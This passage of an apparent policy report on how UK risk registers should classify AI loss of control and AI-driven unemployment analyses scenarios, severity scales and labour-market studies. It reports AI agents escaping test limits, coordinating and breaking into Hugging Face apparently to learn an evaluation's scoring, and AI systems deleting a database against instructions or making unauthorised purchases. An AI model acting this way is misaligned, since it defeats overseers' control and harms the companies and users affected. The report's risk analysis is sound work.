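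Events after July put more pressure on this arrangement. On 4 September, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to Narayan, by then Minister for AI, asking for an update after OpenAI's agents had escaped the limits of a test (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). On 12 October, the government announced that it was preparing for serious incidents involving autonomous AI systems, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

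The announcement contained few commitments. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told ITPro that it included no timetable, no new regulatory power and no obligation on developers. A system for reporting incidents was only under consideration. But the announcement shows that the government can plan for an AI emergency without first adding one to the register.

### The World Economic Forum's two rankings

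The World Economic Forum, a Swiss foundation that brings together business and political leaders, surveyed more than 1,300 experts for its *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026). They rated the likely severity of 33 global risks over the next two years and over the next ten. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th over two years and fifth over ten, the largest rise of any risk.

Because the UK separates acute from chronic risks, officials must choose which document a risk belongs in before they assess it. In the World Economic Forum's survey, respondents can rate the same risk as minor in the near term and severe later, so readers can see the expected change. A chronic entry without scores does not show how severity is expected to change over time.

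The rankings record the experts' opinions about severity and do not show how likely each harm is. They are also relative, so AI could rise because the experts expect it to do more damage or because they expect other risks to do less. The experts answered before the Hugging Face attack, which might have changed their view of the next two years.

A single AI entry also hides differences between scenarios. The World Economic Forum's chapter on long-term AI risks discusses labour markets, society and military uses, and risks in these areas may develop at different speeds. An expert who expected job losses in eight years and a military accident in one year would have to use the same pair of ratings for both.

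### Does the chronic label suit AI?

The chronic label is mostly right for mass unemployment. An emergency team can do little about a ten-year fall in employment, and a worst-case scenario with a single starting date would describe it badly. The chronic format lets officials consider jobs, tax revenue, training and inequality together. The format would be more useful if the government also stated how large a fall in employment would require a response and which ministry should respond.

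Loss of control is harder to place on the matrix. Its likelihood and impact are uncertain, as the House of Lords Library points out, so any position could look more exact than the evidence allows. Loss of control also doesn't fit well with the official description of an acute risk as a "time bound" event, because it might start suddenly and have no clear end.

The government could argue that it doesn't need a separate scenario because, as the guide explains, officials prepare for consequences that many emergencies share, such as power cuts and injuries. A hospital needs a backup generator whether a storm or an AI system has cut off its electricity.

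But the cause can affect the response. Engineers can restore a network once a storm has passed, but if an AI system has broken into the network and is still running, they may have to find and stop it first so that it doesn't attack again. General preparations would help the hospital through the night but would not establish who has the authority to shut the system down. Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* summarises a 2025 report in which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, warned that the risk of major AI incidents was growing as systems became more powerful and widely used.

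Uncertainty is also a weak reason to leave loss of control off the acute list. The government already plans for "disease X", a pandemic caused by a germ that nobody has identified. It assumes that up to half the population would develop symptoms, but accepts that the figure could be higher or lower. The matrix also has a band for risks with a likelihood below 0.2%, so improbable events can qualify. However, officials have more experience of pandemics than of uncontrolled AI, so their first AI scenario would probably need more revision.

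The government could also classify different AI risks separately, just as it treats climate change as a chronic risk and heatwaves and floods as acute ones. It could keep AI in the *Chronic Risks Analysis* and add a sudden loss of control to the National Risk Register. The register would then give emergency planners a specific event to prepare for, while the chronic analysis would still cover gradual changes.

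A gradual loss of control belongs in the chronic analysis, and an acute entry would not cover it. The government plans to publish a new edition before the end of the current Parliament, which could last until 2029.

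## Where does loss of control over AI fit?

A sudden loss of control might need an emergency response within hours, while a gradual one might never produce an emergency at all. The two differ too much to share an assessment, and they are not the only possibilities. "Loss of control" can refer to at least four scenarios:

- Bounded incident: AI systems act outside their limits and do harm, but people stop them.
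- Sudden and permanent loss: AI systems escape human control within days or weeks, and nobody ever regains it.
- Hidden fault: a flaw that was there from the start comes to light only after many organisations depend on the system.
- Gradual surrender: people hand decisions over to AI one by one until they can no longer take them back.

The *International AI Safety Report* defines loss of control as requiring that there is no clear path to regaining control, so a bounded incident may not count. The European code of practice has a broader definition, which covers any case in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, even if they recover that ability the same day. Bounded incidents are worth including because, of the four scenarios, they have the clearest record so far.

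### Three degrees of severity

In November 2025, researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a scale for such events. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) went through 130 publications and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official or expert definitions of loss of control. Only 12 were detailed enough for the team to estimate their economic damage. The team then distinguished three degrees:

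- Deviation: the harm is small, and people can stop it easily at little or no cost.
- Bounded loss of control: the damage is great, and stopping it is difficult and perhaps very expensive, but possible.
- Strict loss of control: the damage is as severe as it can be, and permanent. Human extinction is the main example.

Deviations already happen. One AI system deleted a company's database after its user had told it not to change anything, and another bought something when its user had only asked for the cheapest option. Stix and colleagues do not count these as loss of control because they set the threshold at losses of about $1.4 billion. That is the $1 billion threshold American officials used in 2011 to define a national-level cyberattack on data, adjusted for inflation. Eight of the 12 scenarios are bounded. In one, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and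 hospitals and ports slow severely before people take the affected systems offline. The other four scenarios are strict, and all end in extinction.

The scale has two axes, severity and "persistence". Persistence here means how hard it is to stop the harm while it is unfolding, not how long the damage lasts. The researchers compare this to halting a row of falling dominoes without standing the fallen ones up again. If an AI system destroyed an irreplaceable archive but people shut it down within an hour, the incident would have low persistence and still be irreversible.

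The two axes are also less independent than they look, because Stix and colleagues used the same estimate of economic damage for both. Every scenario therefore falls on a diagonal line. An incident that costs little but is very hard to stop cannot be plotted on that line, although it might be the most useful kind of warning. The researchers accept that economic damage is an imperfect measure and invite others to improve on it.

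They also left out gradual disempowerment because they considered it too uncertain for their method, and they did not estimate how likely any scenario is. The three degrees are therefore useful for separating a bounded incident from a permanent loss of control, but they can't be used to classify gradual disempowerment.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, said current AI systems lacked the capabilities for loss-of-control scenarios. Five months later, from 11 to 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them. It published a technical report on the incident in August.

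METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found in an independent investigation published the same month that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. To METR, the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation was scored, and less at stealing the answers.

The attack would count as a deviation on Apollo's scale unless it cost at least $1.4 billion. That label seems too mild, given that the developer took nine days from the start of the attack to trace it to its own agents. The break-in itself took at most three days, so the delay was in the discovery.

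The attack does not contradict the February assessment outright, because people regained control. But it is strong evidence that agents can get past the limits of a test, work together in large numbers and attack a real company, and that their developer may not notice at the time. These are some of the steps that would lead to a permanent loss of control. Anyone who had thought these steps impossible, or many years away, should now consider a permanent loss more likely.

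The attack is much weaker evidence about the last step, in which AI systems withstand a determined effort to stop them, because nobody has observed that step. If METR is right that the agents attacked in order to do well in a test, that goal gave them no obvious reason to hold on to power after the test ended.

A record of contained incidents also leaves the risk of escape uncertain. Suppose developers had recorded 80 incidents and contained every one. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true escape rate, meaning the share of incidents that developers fail to contain, could be anywhere from zero to about 3.7%. Another 80 incidents would bring about an 8% chance of at least one escape if the rate were 0.1%, and about a 95% chance if it were 3.7%. Even this wide range assumes that future incidents resemble past ones, which becomes doubtful as models become more capable.

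### Faults that testing misses

An AI can have a hidden fault without being hostile or seeking power. Stix and colleagues distinguish misalignment from "pure malfunctions", which they argue might occur even if developers solved the problem of giving AI the right goals.

Suppose a model ignores an instruction to stop in one out of every million tasks. A developer who tests it on 100,000 tasks has only about a 10% chance of seeing the fault. If organisations then give the model 10 million tasks a day, it will ignore such an instruction about ten times a day. Most of these failures might be harmless, and some users would report them. But a rare condition, such as a faulty update sent to every copy, could also trigger the fault in all of them at once.

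The damage can then spread to other systems. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) gives two examples: a software bug that makes dependent systems fail, and corrupted data that passes through shared training processes. If each system builds on the output of the last, a small error can grow at every stage.

It may also be impossible to tell when control was lost. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a "creeping problem" because people might already be on a path to serious harm before any damage appears. An assessor who dates the harm from the first visible damage would miss the period when the fault would have been easiest to correct.

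### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In the more familiar, decisive one, AI far more capable than people causes an abrupt, large-scale event that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.

The usual argument for a decisive catastrophe has two premises. One is that an AI system can combine any level of intelligence with almost any goal, so a highly capable system need not share people's goals. The other is that most goals are easier to achieve with more resources, and harder to achieve if someone switches the system off. In a thought experiment by Bostrom, a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make paperclips takes over whatever it needs to make more of them and removes anyone who might stop it. Each resource it gains makes the next one easier to obtain, and nothing counteracts its growth.

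This argument makes it plausible that a capable system would resist control, but it doesn't show how likely anyone is to build one with such a goal and enough power to act on it.

In the accumulative version, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh describes three differences:

| | Decisive risk | Accumulative risk |
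|---|---|---|
| Source | One superintelligent system | Many AI systems, each causing local disruption |
| Spread | Rapidly through almost every part of society | Along particular connections between parts of society |
| Development | Immediate acceleration in one direction | Slow loss of resilience, then collapse |

Her illustration is set in 2040. By then AI has flooded public debate with convincing fakes, made household devices easy to hack, helped governments watch their citizens and destabilised the economy. An AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments struggling with crises at home fail to coordinate a global response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

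The illustration ends with a sudden catastrophe, but the weakness behind it takes years to develop. Society could collapse in this scenario even if criminals or governments directed each of these AI systems throughout, so only the accumulative paths in which people lose the ability to direct AI belong under loss of control.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more closely connected, and cites how quickly Covid-19 became a global emergency. This example supports the claim that a collapse could spread everywhere, but it is much weaker evidence that the collapse would be permanent, since most economies recovered from the pandemic's disruption.

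Another objection is that nobody could track so many small effects or predict their combined result. Kasirzadeh sees this complexity as a reason to build better monitoring, with measures of how close society is to a critical threshold. That is a sensible research aim, but she leaves the choice of thresholds to later work. Until someone specifies what to measure and which values are dangerous, officials cannot use such monitoring to tell whether a collapse is near.

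### How people could lose influence gradually

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a path that needs neither a superintelligent system nor a triggering event. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures broadly give people what they want, though far from perfectly.
2. They do so partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting, and partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation.
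3. AI could replace people in almost all of these roles, and competition would push companies and governments to let it.
4. As institutions need people less, they have less reason to serve them, and people have less power to make them do so.
5. A loss of influence in one area weakens people's influence in the others.
6. In the end, people may be unable to control resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps unable even to secure food and shelter.

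The argument depends mostly on the second step. A government funded by taxes on workers has a financial reason to keep them healthy and educated. It also needs soldiers and police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and machines did most of the policing, both restraints would weaken. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to "rentier states", which get their income from sources such as oil and can therefore give their citizens less attention.

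People could lose control over AI even if every AI system follows its instructions. A company might replace its managers with AI because its competitors have done so, and the AI might run the company exactly as the owners asked. If thousands of companies and ministries made the same decision, most people could still end up with little influence.

The fifth step is that using one institution to keep another in check can make other problems worse. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay every citizen an income, but citizens would then depend on the government for their living, and it would no longer need their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, because solving the economic problem makes the political one more serious.

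Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have a shrinking say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Neither would show up in growth figures, since output could rise throughout.

### Could people stop a gradual surrender?

The main disagreement is about whether people would notice in time and still be able to act. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online essay, argues that people could respond to the problems as they emerge. A takeover by AI might become obvious only when it was too late to resist, but a gradual process would give people time to study it, and they could use AI to do so. The essay takes this as a reason to leave most of the work until later.

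The process Kulveit and colleagues describe gives people useful extra time, but it also damages their means of responding. After 15 years of automation, a parliament that wanted to restrict AI in government might need the same AI to draft the law and run the ministries. The case for waiting is therefore strongest early on, when people can still reverse course but have the least evidence that they need to.

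*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal study of liability for AI agents, argues that people will keep the power to elect representatives and regulate AI, and that the remedies are therefore political, such as government support for people who lose their jobs to automation. Kulveit and colleagues accept that elections may continue, but expect them to matter less if politicians rely on AI to advise them and to write and carry out laws.

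Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one, so strong institutions may survive when a government needs its citizens' taxes less. But Norway still needed Norwegians to staff its ministries, courts and army, so its example doesn't show what happens when a government no longer needs its citizens for that work either.

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that both gradual accounts leave out organised resistance. Both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team include many feedback loops that make matters worse, but none that slow the process. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, and may be better able to organise than the textile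 workers were.

Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be global. The European Union may absorb job losses better than the United States because of its tradition of labour protection and social security, and the Chinese government has tighter control over how companies introduce AI. If one large region kept people in charge, others could learn from it. Kulveit and colleagues, however, expect countries that hold back on AI to fall behind in economic and military competition, and they think AI-assisted surveillance could let governments stop protests before they grow.

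If this criticism is right, a smooth slide into permanent disempowerment is less likely, but a good outcome is not necessarily more likely. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. He also expects that fear of advanced AI could cause serious conflict, so the result might be a faster and more violent crisis than either gradual account describes.

### When is lost influence permanent?

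People can delegate a decision without losing control of it, as patients do when they let surgeons operate on them and voters do when they let parliaments make laws. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* even suggests that refusing to hand over control to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it. A country might let AI set its hospital budgets, electricity prices and prison sentences and still be in control if a new government could change the rules or replace the system. But if officials no longer understood the system and nobody else could do its work, the legal power to replace it would be of little use.

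The test divides a gradual surrender of control into an earlier, reversible stage and a later, irreversible one, but the boundary may be visible only afterwards. Kulveit and colleagues call the loss of influence "effectively irreversible", which seems to describe the later stage. Applying that description to the first few delegated decisions would exaggerate the danger, but an assessor would miss the danger by considering only whether those decisions can be reversed today.

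Evidence about the present stage is limited. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies disempowerment in people's actual use of language models, the technology behind chatbots. It examines individual situations and describes the scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* as more permanent, structural and pervasive. It also predicts that people will compete against teams of humans and AI before they compete against AI alone. The early years might therefore look like ordinary competition between workers.

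### How far experts disagree

Published estimates of the danger differ partly because they cover different outcomes and periods. Saeri and colleagues cite a 2022 forecasting tournament whose participants put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. The current generation of AI agents did not exist at the time.

In their late 2025 survey, Saeri and colleagues also asked experts to assume that organisations had taken practical safety measures. The panel still gave each of the 24 risks, including AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. This is compatible with a 3% chance of extinction, because a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe. Such a loss is about 70 times the lower limit for Apollo's bounded category, but still far from permanent ruin.

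Stix and colleagues give no numerical probability, but they think society is highly likely to face a loss-of-control threat at some point. They expect companies and governments to give AI more and more access to important systems, until a single malfunction or misaligned system could cause a disaster. They call this a "state of vulnerability".

A claim that a threat will "eventually" arise does not imply that it is likely to arise soon. A constant 1% chance per year adds up to about 5% over five years and 63% over a century, so someone could think the threat almost inevitable in the long run but improbable before the next election. The claim also includes limited threats and does not imply that extinction is likely.

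Well-known researchers are no closer to agreement. Jedlička names Yann LeCun, Ilya Sutskever, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton as examples of views ranging from highly optimistic to highly pessimistic. The figures above don't include a probability for a gradual surrender of control, although Kulveit and colleagues call the risk substantial. This is deep uncertainty, because experts disagree about the causal model as well as the odds.

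### A risk class for each scenario

No published work appears to apply Klinke and Renn's six classes to loss of control, so the assignments in the table are this report's own. Another assessor could reasonably choose differently.

| Scenario | Probability | Damage | Incertitude | Reversibility | Delay | Class | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded incident | Small incidents have happened; rate of large ones unknown | Limited to high | Mainly about probability | Mostly reversible | Hours to weeks | Cyclops | Damocles |
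| Sudden and permanent loss | Unknown | Extreme | Very high | Irreversible by definition | Short once it begins | Pandora | Cyclops |
| Hidden fault | Unknown | Minor to extreme | Very high | Depends on whether people can withdraw the system | Months or years | Pythia | Pandora |
| Gradual surrender | Unknown and disputed | High to extreme | Very high | Reversible early, perhaps not later | Years to decades | Pandora | Cassandra |

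A large bounded incident belongs in the Cyclops class because assessors can describe the possible damage much better than its probability. They can estimate the damage from a week without hospital computers, but they have no long record from which to calculate how often AI will cause such an outage. The Cyclops strategy of finding out the probability first also makes sense, since people survive each incident and can learn from it.

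A bounded incident could be classed as Damocles because it resembles an industrial accident, which is rare, severe and open to engineering safeguards. But nuclear engineers know from long experience how often many plant parts fail, whereas AI developers replace their models every few months and have less time to learn how often each one fails. If careful reporting over several years showed that large incidents were rare, Damocles would become the better choice. Incidents on the scale of the Hugging Face attack may be too small for either class, though they help assessors estimate the odds of larger ones.

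Pandora is the best match for a sudden and permanent loss of control because the damage would be widespread, lasting and irreversible. The extent of the damage is also uncertain, since humanity could go extinct or people could live comfortably but never again have a say in their future. The strategy for Pandora risks is to look for substitutes, which here could mean using AI that is less autonomous for the same work.

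Klinke and Renn's examples support classifying loss of control as a Cyclops risk instead. They put the failure of a nuclear early-warning system in that class, and loss of control also combines an unknown probability with enormous damage. Their example suggests that the exact extent of the damage matters little once it is clearly extreme. However, the first response to a Cyclops risk is research, and nobody could use a permanent loss of control to improve the next estimate. Damocles, where Klinke and Renn put meteorite impacts, fits poorly because astronomers can estimate the rate of impacts from craters and observations, while the probability of loss of control is unknown.

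A hidden fault fits the Pythia class, since neither its probability nor its damage is known before it appears. The same fault might corrupt a few documents or disable safety controls in thousands of organisations. The precautions for Pythia risks suit hidden faults well, because releasing a system to a few users for a limited time would restrict the damage while they looked for faults.

Pandora would be the better class if people could not withdraw the faulty system. A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers, but if it has let anyone download the model, copies will remain in use after the company discovers the fault. The same fault could therefore belong to a different risk class depending on how the model was released.

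A gradual surrender of control to AI is the hardest scenario to classify. It resembles Klinke and Renn's hypothetical Pandora substance, which many countries already use and whose irreversible effects scientists only suspect. It also shares much with their Cassandra class, since the damage would come late, each step would bring an immediate benefit, and governments would have little reason to act before the next election. But it fits less well there, because Cassandra requires a high and well-established probability, which this scenario does not have.

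The Pandora label does not reflect delay, so it applies equally to a sudden loss of control, which people might have days to respond to, and a gradual one, which they might have decades to respond to. For a gradual loss, planners would need to add the Cassandra measures, especially institutions that stay responsible for the problem when governments change.

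## Where does mass unemployment caused by AI fit?

Mass unemployment could be one stage of a gradual surrender of control, but it would also do harm in a country whose citizens kept all their political power. People who warn that AI will destroy jobs may mean any of three things:

- Displacement: AI takes over some people's work and leaves them worse off, but total employment holds up.
- Jobs slump: total employment falls for several years because old jobs disappear faster than new ones appear, and then it recovers.
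- Permanent decline: AI does most work so cheaply that paid human work shrinks for good.

All three would begin with some people losing work to AI, so early job losses cannot show by themselves which one is under way.

### How automation removes and creates work

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) treats production as a set of tasks that either people or machines can do. When machines take over a task, employers need fewer people for it. But cheaper production also lets firms sell more and leaves customers with money to spend elsewhere, which raises demand for the tasks that people still do. New technology also creates new tasks, many of which go to people.

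Suppose an insurer employs 100 clerks and AI takes over 40% of their work. If sales stay the same, 60 clerks are enough. If lower prices raise sales by 25%, the insurer needs 75, and if checking the AI's decisions creates 15 new jobs, it employs 90 people. The other ten have to find work elsewhere.

New tasks may not create as much demand for labour as automation removes. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation reduced the demand for labour in the United States by about 0.48% a year between 1947 and 1987, while new tasks raised it by 0.47%. Over the next 30 years, the loss grew to 0.70% a year and the gain shrank to 0.35%. They inferred these figures from labour's share of income in each industry, so other causes may account for part of the change. American unemployment was still below 5% in 2017, which suggests that automation can outpace new tasks and hold down pay without causing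 mass unemployment.

A jobs slump could happen even if every lost job were eventually replaced. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues that job losses appear before job creation, and uses American census data to separate employment in established firms from that in firms that entered later. An established firm can cut posts within months, but people must first found and expand the firms that hire for new kinds of work. If AI removed 2% of jobs a year and each replacement appeared three years later, about 6% of jobs would be missing at any time. The shortfall would last until the losses slowed or the replacements came sooner.

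### When machines can do nearly every task

A permanent decline would require people to run out of tasks that they can do better or more cheaply than machines. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models this possibility, defining AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do every task people can do. The model assumes that AI gradually automates more complex tasks. If there is no limit to the complexity of the tasks people can do, and automation is slow enough, there is always enough work left for them and wages can rise indefinitely. If there is a limit and AI reaches it, wages collapse. Wages can also fall earlier if automation frees workers faster than investment creates the equipment and buildings they need for other work.

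Once a machine can do the same work as a person, employers won't pay the person more than the machine costs. If AI does an hour's worth of bookkeeping for $20 and the cost falls by 30% a year, the same work costs about $3.40 after five years. Some people might accept that wage, and many others would stop looking for work, so official unemployment could stay fairly low. Jobs would remain where customers want a human, as in sport or religious ministry, but nobody knows how many such jobs there could be.

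In the model, wages can rise for years before they collapse, because the tasks left to people become more valuable as machines do the rest. Healthy wages today are therefore weak evidence against a permanent decline. But the model assumes, rather than shows, that human abilities have a limit and that AI will reach it.

### A gap among young American workers

The best-known evidence of displacement comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed a fixed group of ADP's client firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers in any month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how far language models could automate their tasks.

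Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15%.

The 19% figure mainly reflects firms hiring fewer of these young people, not 19% of them losing their jobs. Those already employed did not leave exposed jobs at a higher rate than before. Experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap. Total employment in these firms rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues see no sign of widespread job losses.

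Some details point to AI as a cause. Young workers lost ground mainly in occupations where people use AI to complete tasks outright, while employment was flat or rising in those where people mostly use it as an aid. This may be because new graduates know mostly what textbooks and manuals can teach, which language models have also learned, while experienced workers know things that only practice teaches.

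Other details make the cause less clear. The gap in young people's employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations was about 18 percentage points, but it shrank to about 9 when the researchers allowed for the share of college graduates in each occupation. Employers may have wanted fewer graduates for reasons unrelated to AI, or AI may affect graduates most because it does graduates' work, and the data cannot separate these explanations. Exposed and unexposed occupations had also begun to diverge at times before ChatGPT, especially during the Covid-19 pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused.

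### The case for remote work

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, instead blame working from home, which spread just before generative AI did and makes new employees harder to train and supervise. They studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. According to Fortune (2026), the share of new hires going to junior workers fell 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level in each of the four countries.

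Remote work and AI each seem to work as explanations when tested alone. When Lambert and Schindler estimated both effects together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. The Irish Times' *What if remote working, not AI, is to blame* (2026) gives two examples. Lawyers can work remotely and are less exposed to AI, yet firms have hired few junior ones. Receptionists are highly exposed to AI but work in person, and hiring for their jobs has held up better.

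A study from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York supports this view. CBS News' *This is the main reason some college grads are struggling* (2026) reports that average unemployment among American graduates under 29 rose from 3.1% in 2017–2019 to 3.7% in 2022–2025, and that the researchers attribute 64% of the rise since the pandemic to remote work. According to WQCS's *Remote work -- not AI -- has sidelined recent college graduates, research finds* (2026), they also found that one large technology company switched from hiring new graduates to hiring people about ten years older when it adopted remote work, then hired graduates again after calling staff back to the office. AI can't easily explain that reversal, though a single company is weak evidence about the whole economy.

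Brynjolfsson and colleagues disagree. When they accounted for remote work using Lambert and Schindler's measure, their 18-point gap only fell to about 15. The two teams may disagree partly because they counted different things. Lambert and Schindler looked mainly at who gets hired, in four countries up to 2025, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues' ADP study counted young people in work at American firms up to mid-2026. The effects of AI and remote work are also hard to separate because the same jobs tend to be exposed to both. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) gives the correlation between the two exposures in Lambert and Schindler's data as 0.7, so the answer depends heavily on the minority of occupations exposed to only one, such as law or reception work.

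The timing offers some support for both explanations. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the economist David Deming says that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT appeared, which makes AI an unlikely original cause. But the gap in the payroll data was still widening in 2026, years after remote work had spread. The causes may also reinforce each other. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* argues that the pandemic broke junior office jobs into separate routine tasks that machines could read. If that is right, the fall can't be neatly divided into a percentage due to AI and a percentage due to remote work.

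### Newer data

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, September 2026) gives the first estimates for the summer of 2026, when that year's graduating class entered the job market. Fairlie and Wu used the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey. Unemployment among graduates aged 22–25 is always higher in June, July and August, so they compared the summer of 2026 with earlier summers, and recent graduates with both older graduates and young people without degrees. They found no spike and no significant rise relative to either group. Counting people who wanted a job but were not actively looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

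Their result is compatible with the 19% gap. A graduate who cannot find work as a programmer and takes a restaurant job lowers young people's employment in exposed occupations but does not count as unemployed. Household surveys also contain too few young workers in each occupation to detect modest changes reliably.

In *AI, work from home, and the young-graduate job market*, Tedeschi (2026) found in November that 88% of American graduates aged 22–26 were employed in September 2026, one percentage point lower than three years earlier. Employment has fallen slightly more since 2019 among young people without degrees, although fewer of them work in jobs exposed to AI. In the public data, he sees a strong effect from remote work and a weaker one from AI. But he also cites a study of linked census records by Orr, Tucker and Warren, who grouped graduates by subject of study instead of eventual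 job, which also captures those who failed to get the kind of job they had trained for. After late 2022, initial employment among graduates from the most exposed tenth of subjects fell by about five percentage points relative to those from less exposed subjects, and their initial earnings fell by about 13%.

There is little sign of a larger effect in Europe. Tedeschi cites a Finnish study that found no systematic displacement of young workers by AI up to September 2025. In the United Kingdom, unemployment among graduates 15 months after their degree rose from 6.2% to 6.8%. Analysts mostly blamed the weak economy, according to FE News' *Graduate Job Prospects Shaped more by the Economy and Public Sector Funding* (2026), but they also saw signs that AI might be replacing some programmers, management consultants and graphic designers.

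Together, the studies make it fairly likely that AI has displaced some young workers, though how many is disputed. The effect on the whole economy is still small. CBS News reports an estimate by Goldman Sachs, an investment bank, that AI has added 0.1 percentage points to the American unemployment rate of 4.3%. That is roughly 170,000 people in a labour force of about 170 million.

### Why a gap between occupations cannot settle the larger claims

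Most of these studies compare occupations more exposed to AI with those less exposed. This comparison cannot measure the effect on total employment. Suppose two occupations each employ 100 people, and AI moves ten jobs from the first to the second. The first now has 18% fewer workers than the second, but total employment is unchanged. If AI instead removed ten jobs from each, the comparison would show no difference, even though 20 people would be out of work.

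Total employment is the right thing to measure, but it changes with interest rates, trade and migration as well as with AI. It can also hide changes in small groups. Workers aged 22–25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, so a sharp fall in their hiring barely changes the total.

The data also describe how firms used the AI available up to mid-2026. Researchers can use them to test whether displacement has begun, and a few more years of data might show whether a slump has begun. Current payroll records cannot show whether there will be a permanent decline, because that depends on machines that can do nearly everything people do and on how firms respond to them.

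### Do people and places recover?

*Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) used American Social Security records to follow men who had lost steady jobs in mass layoffs. Over the next 20 years, they lost an average of 1.4 years of their earlier pay if national unemployment was below 6% at the time of the layoff, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%. Many found new jobs at lower wages, so employment figures alone would have missed much of the damage. The results also suggest that displacement would cost each person about twice as much if it happened when unemployment was high.

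Young people who struggle to get a first job may recover better. Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz (2012) found that Canadians who graduated from college in a typical recession initially earned about 9% less, but the gap disappeared within about ten years. That recovery depended on firms hiring again. If AI permanently removed the junior jobs in which people learn a profession, later hiring might not repair the damage.

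Competition from Chinese imports is a closer match for a lasting shock. *The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) compared American regions that made goods similar to China's exports with regions that did not, and attributed about a quarter of the fall in manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to the imports. *Places versus People* (Autor, Dorn and other colleagues, 2025) followed the same kinds of regions until 2019. After 2010, total employment in the affected places more than recovered, but few former factory workers moved into the new jobs, which were often in services such as health care and retail. Most of those jobs went to immigrants or to people who had been too young to work when the factories closed.

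So the damage was reversible for the regions but largely permanent for many of the workers. A machinist who lost his job at 55 gains little if the town's jobs return when he is 70. Money can replace his lost wages, but not the last decade of his career. An assessor who records "reversible" has to specify whether that means for the economy or for the people who were working when the harm began.

A temporary slump can also leave an economy with higher unemployment long after the slump's cause has gone, an effect economists call hysteresis. Blanchard and Summers (1986) used it to explain why European unemployment rose in the 1970s and stayed high through the 1980s. People who are out of work for years lose skills and contacts, employers become wary of them, and workers who still have jobs may bargain for higher pay instead of more hiring. Yagan (2019), in *Employment Hysteresis from the Great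 Recession*, found the effect in the United States too. Where local unemployment had risen by one extra percentage point in 2007–2009, the employment rate of the people affected was still more than 0.3 points lower in 2015.

Despite hysteresis, national unemployment fell from 10% in October 2009, during that slump, to 3.5% in late 2019. In this report's terms, the harm was persistent but reversible, and a government could plausibly have shortened it.

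These precedents are much less informative about a permanent decline in work. Laid-off factory workers could look for jobs in industries that still needed people, and the surge in Chinese imports levelled off around 2010. AI could affect many occupations at once and keep improving while workers retrain. In principle, a government could still reverse the decline by reserving certain jobs for people. But voters might refuse to pay for this policy if other countries were producing the same things far more cheaply with AI, and the decline would then be irreversible in the looser sense.

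### Is less work a harm?

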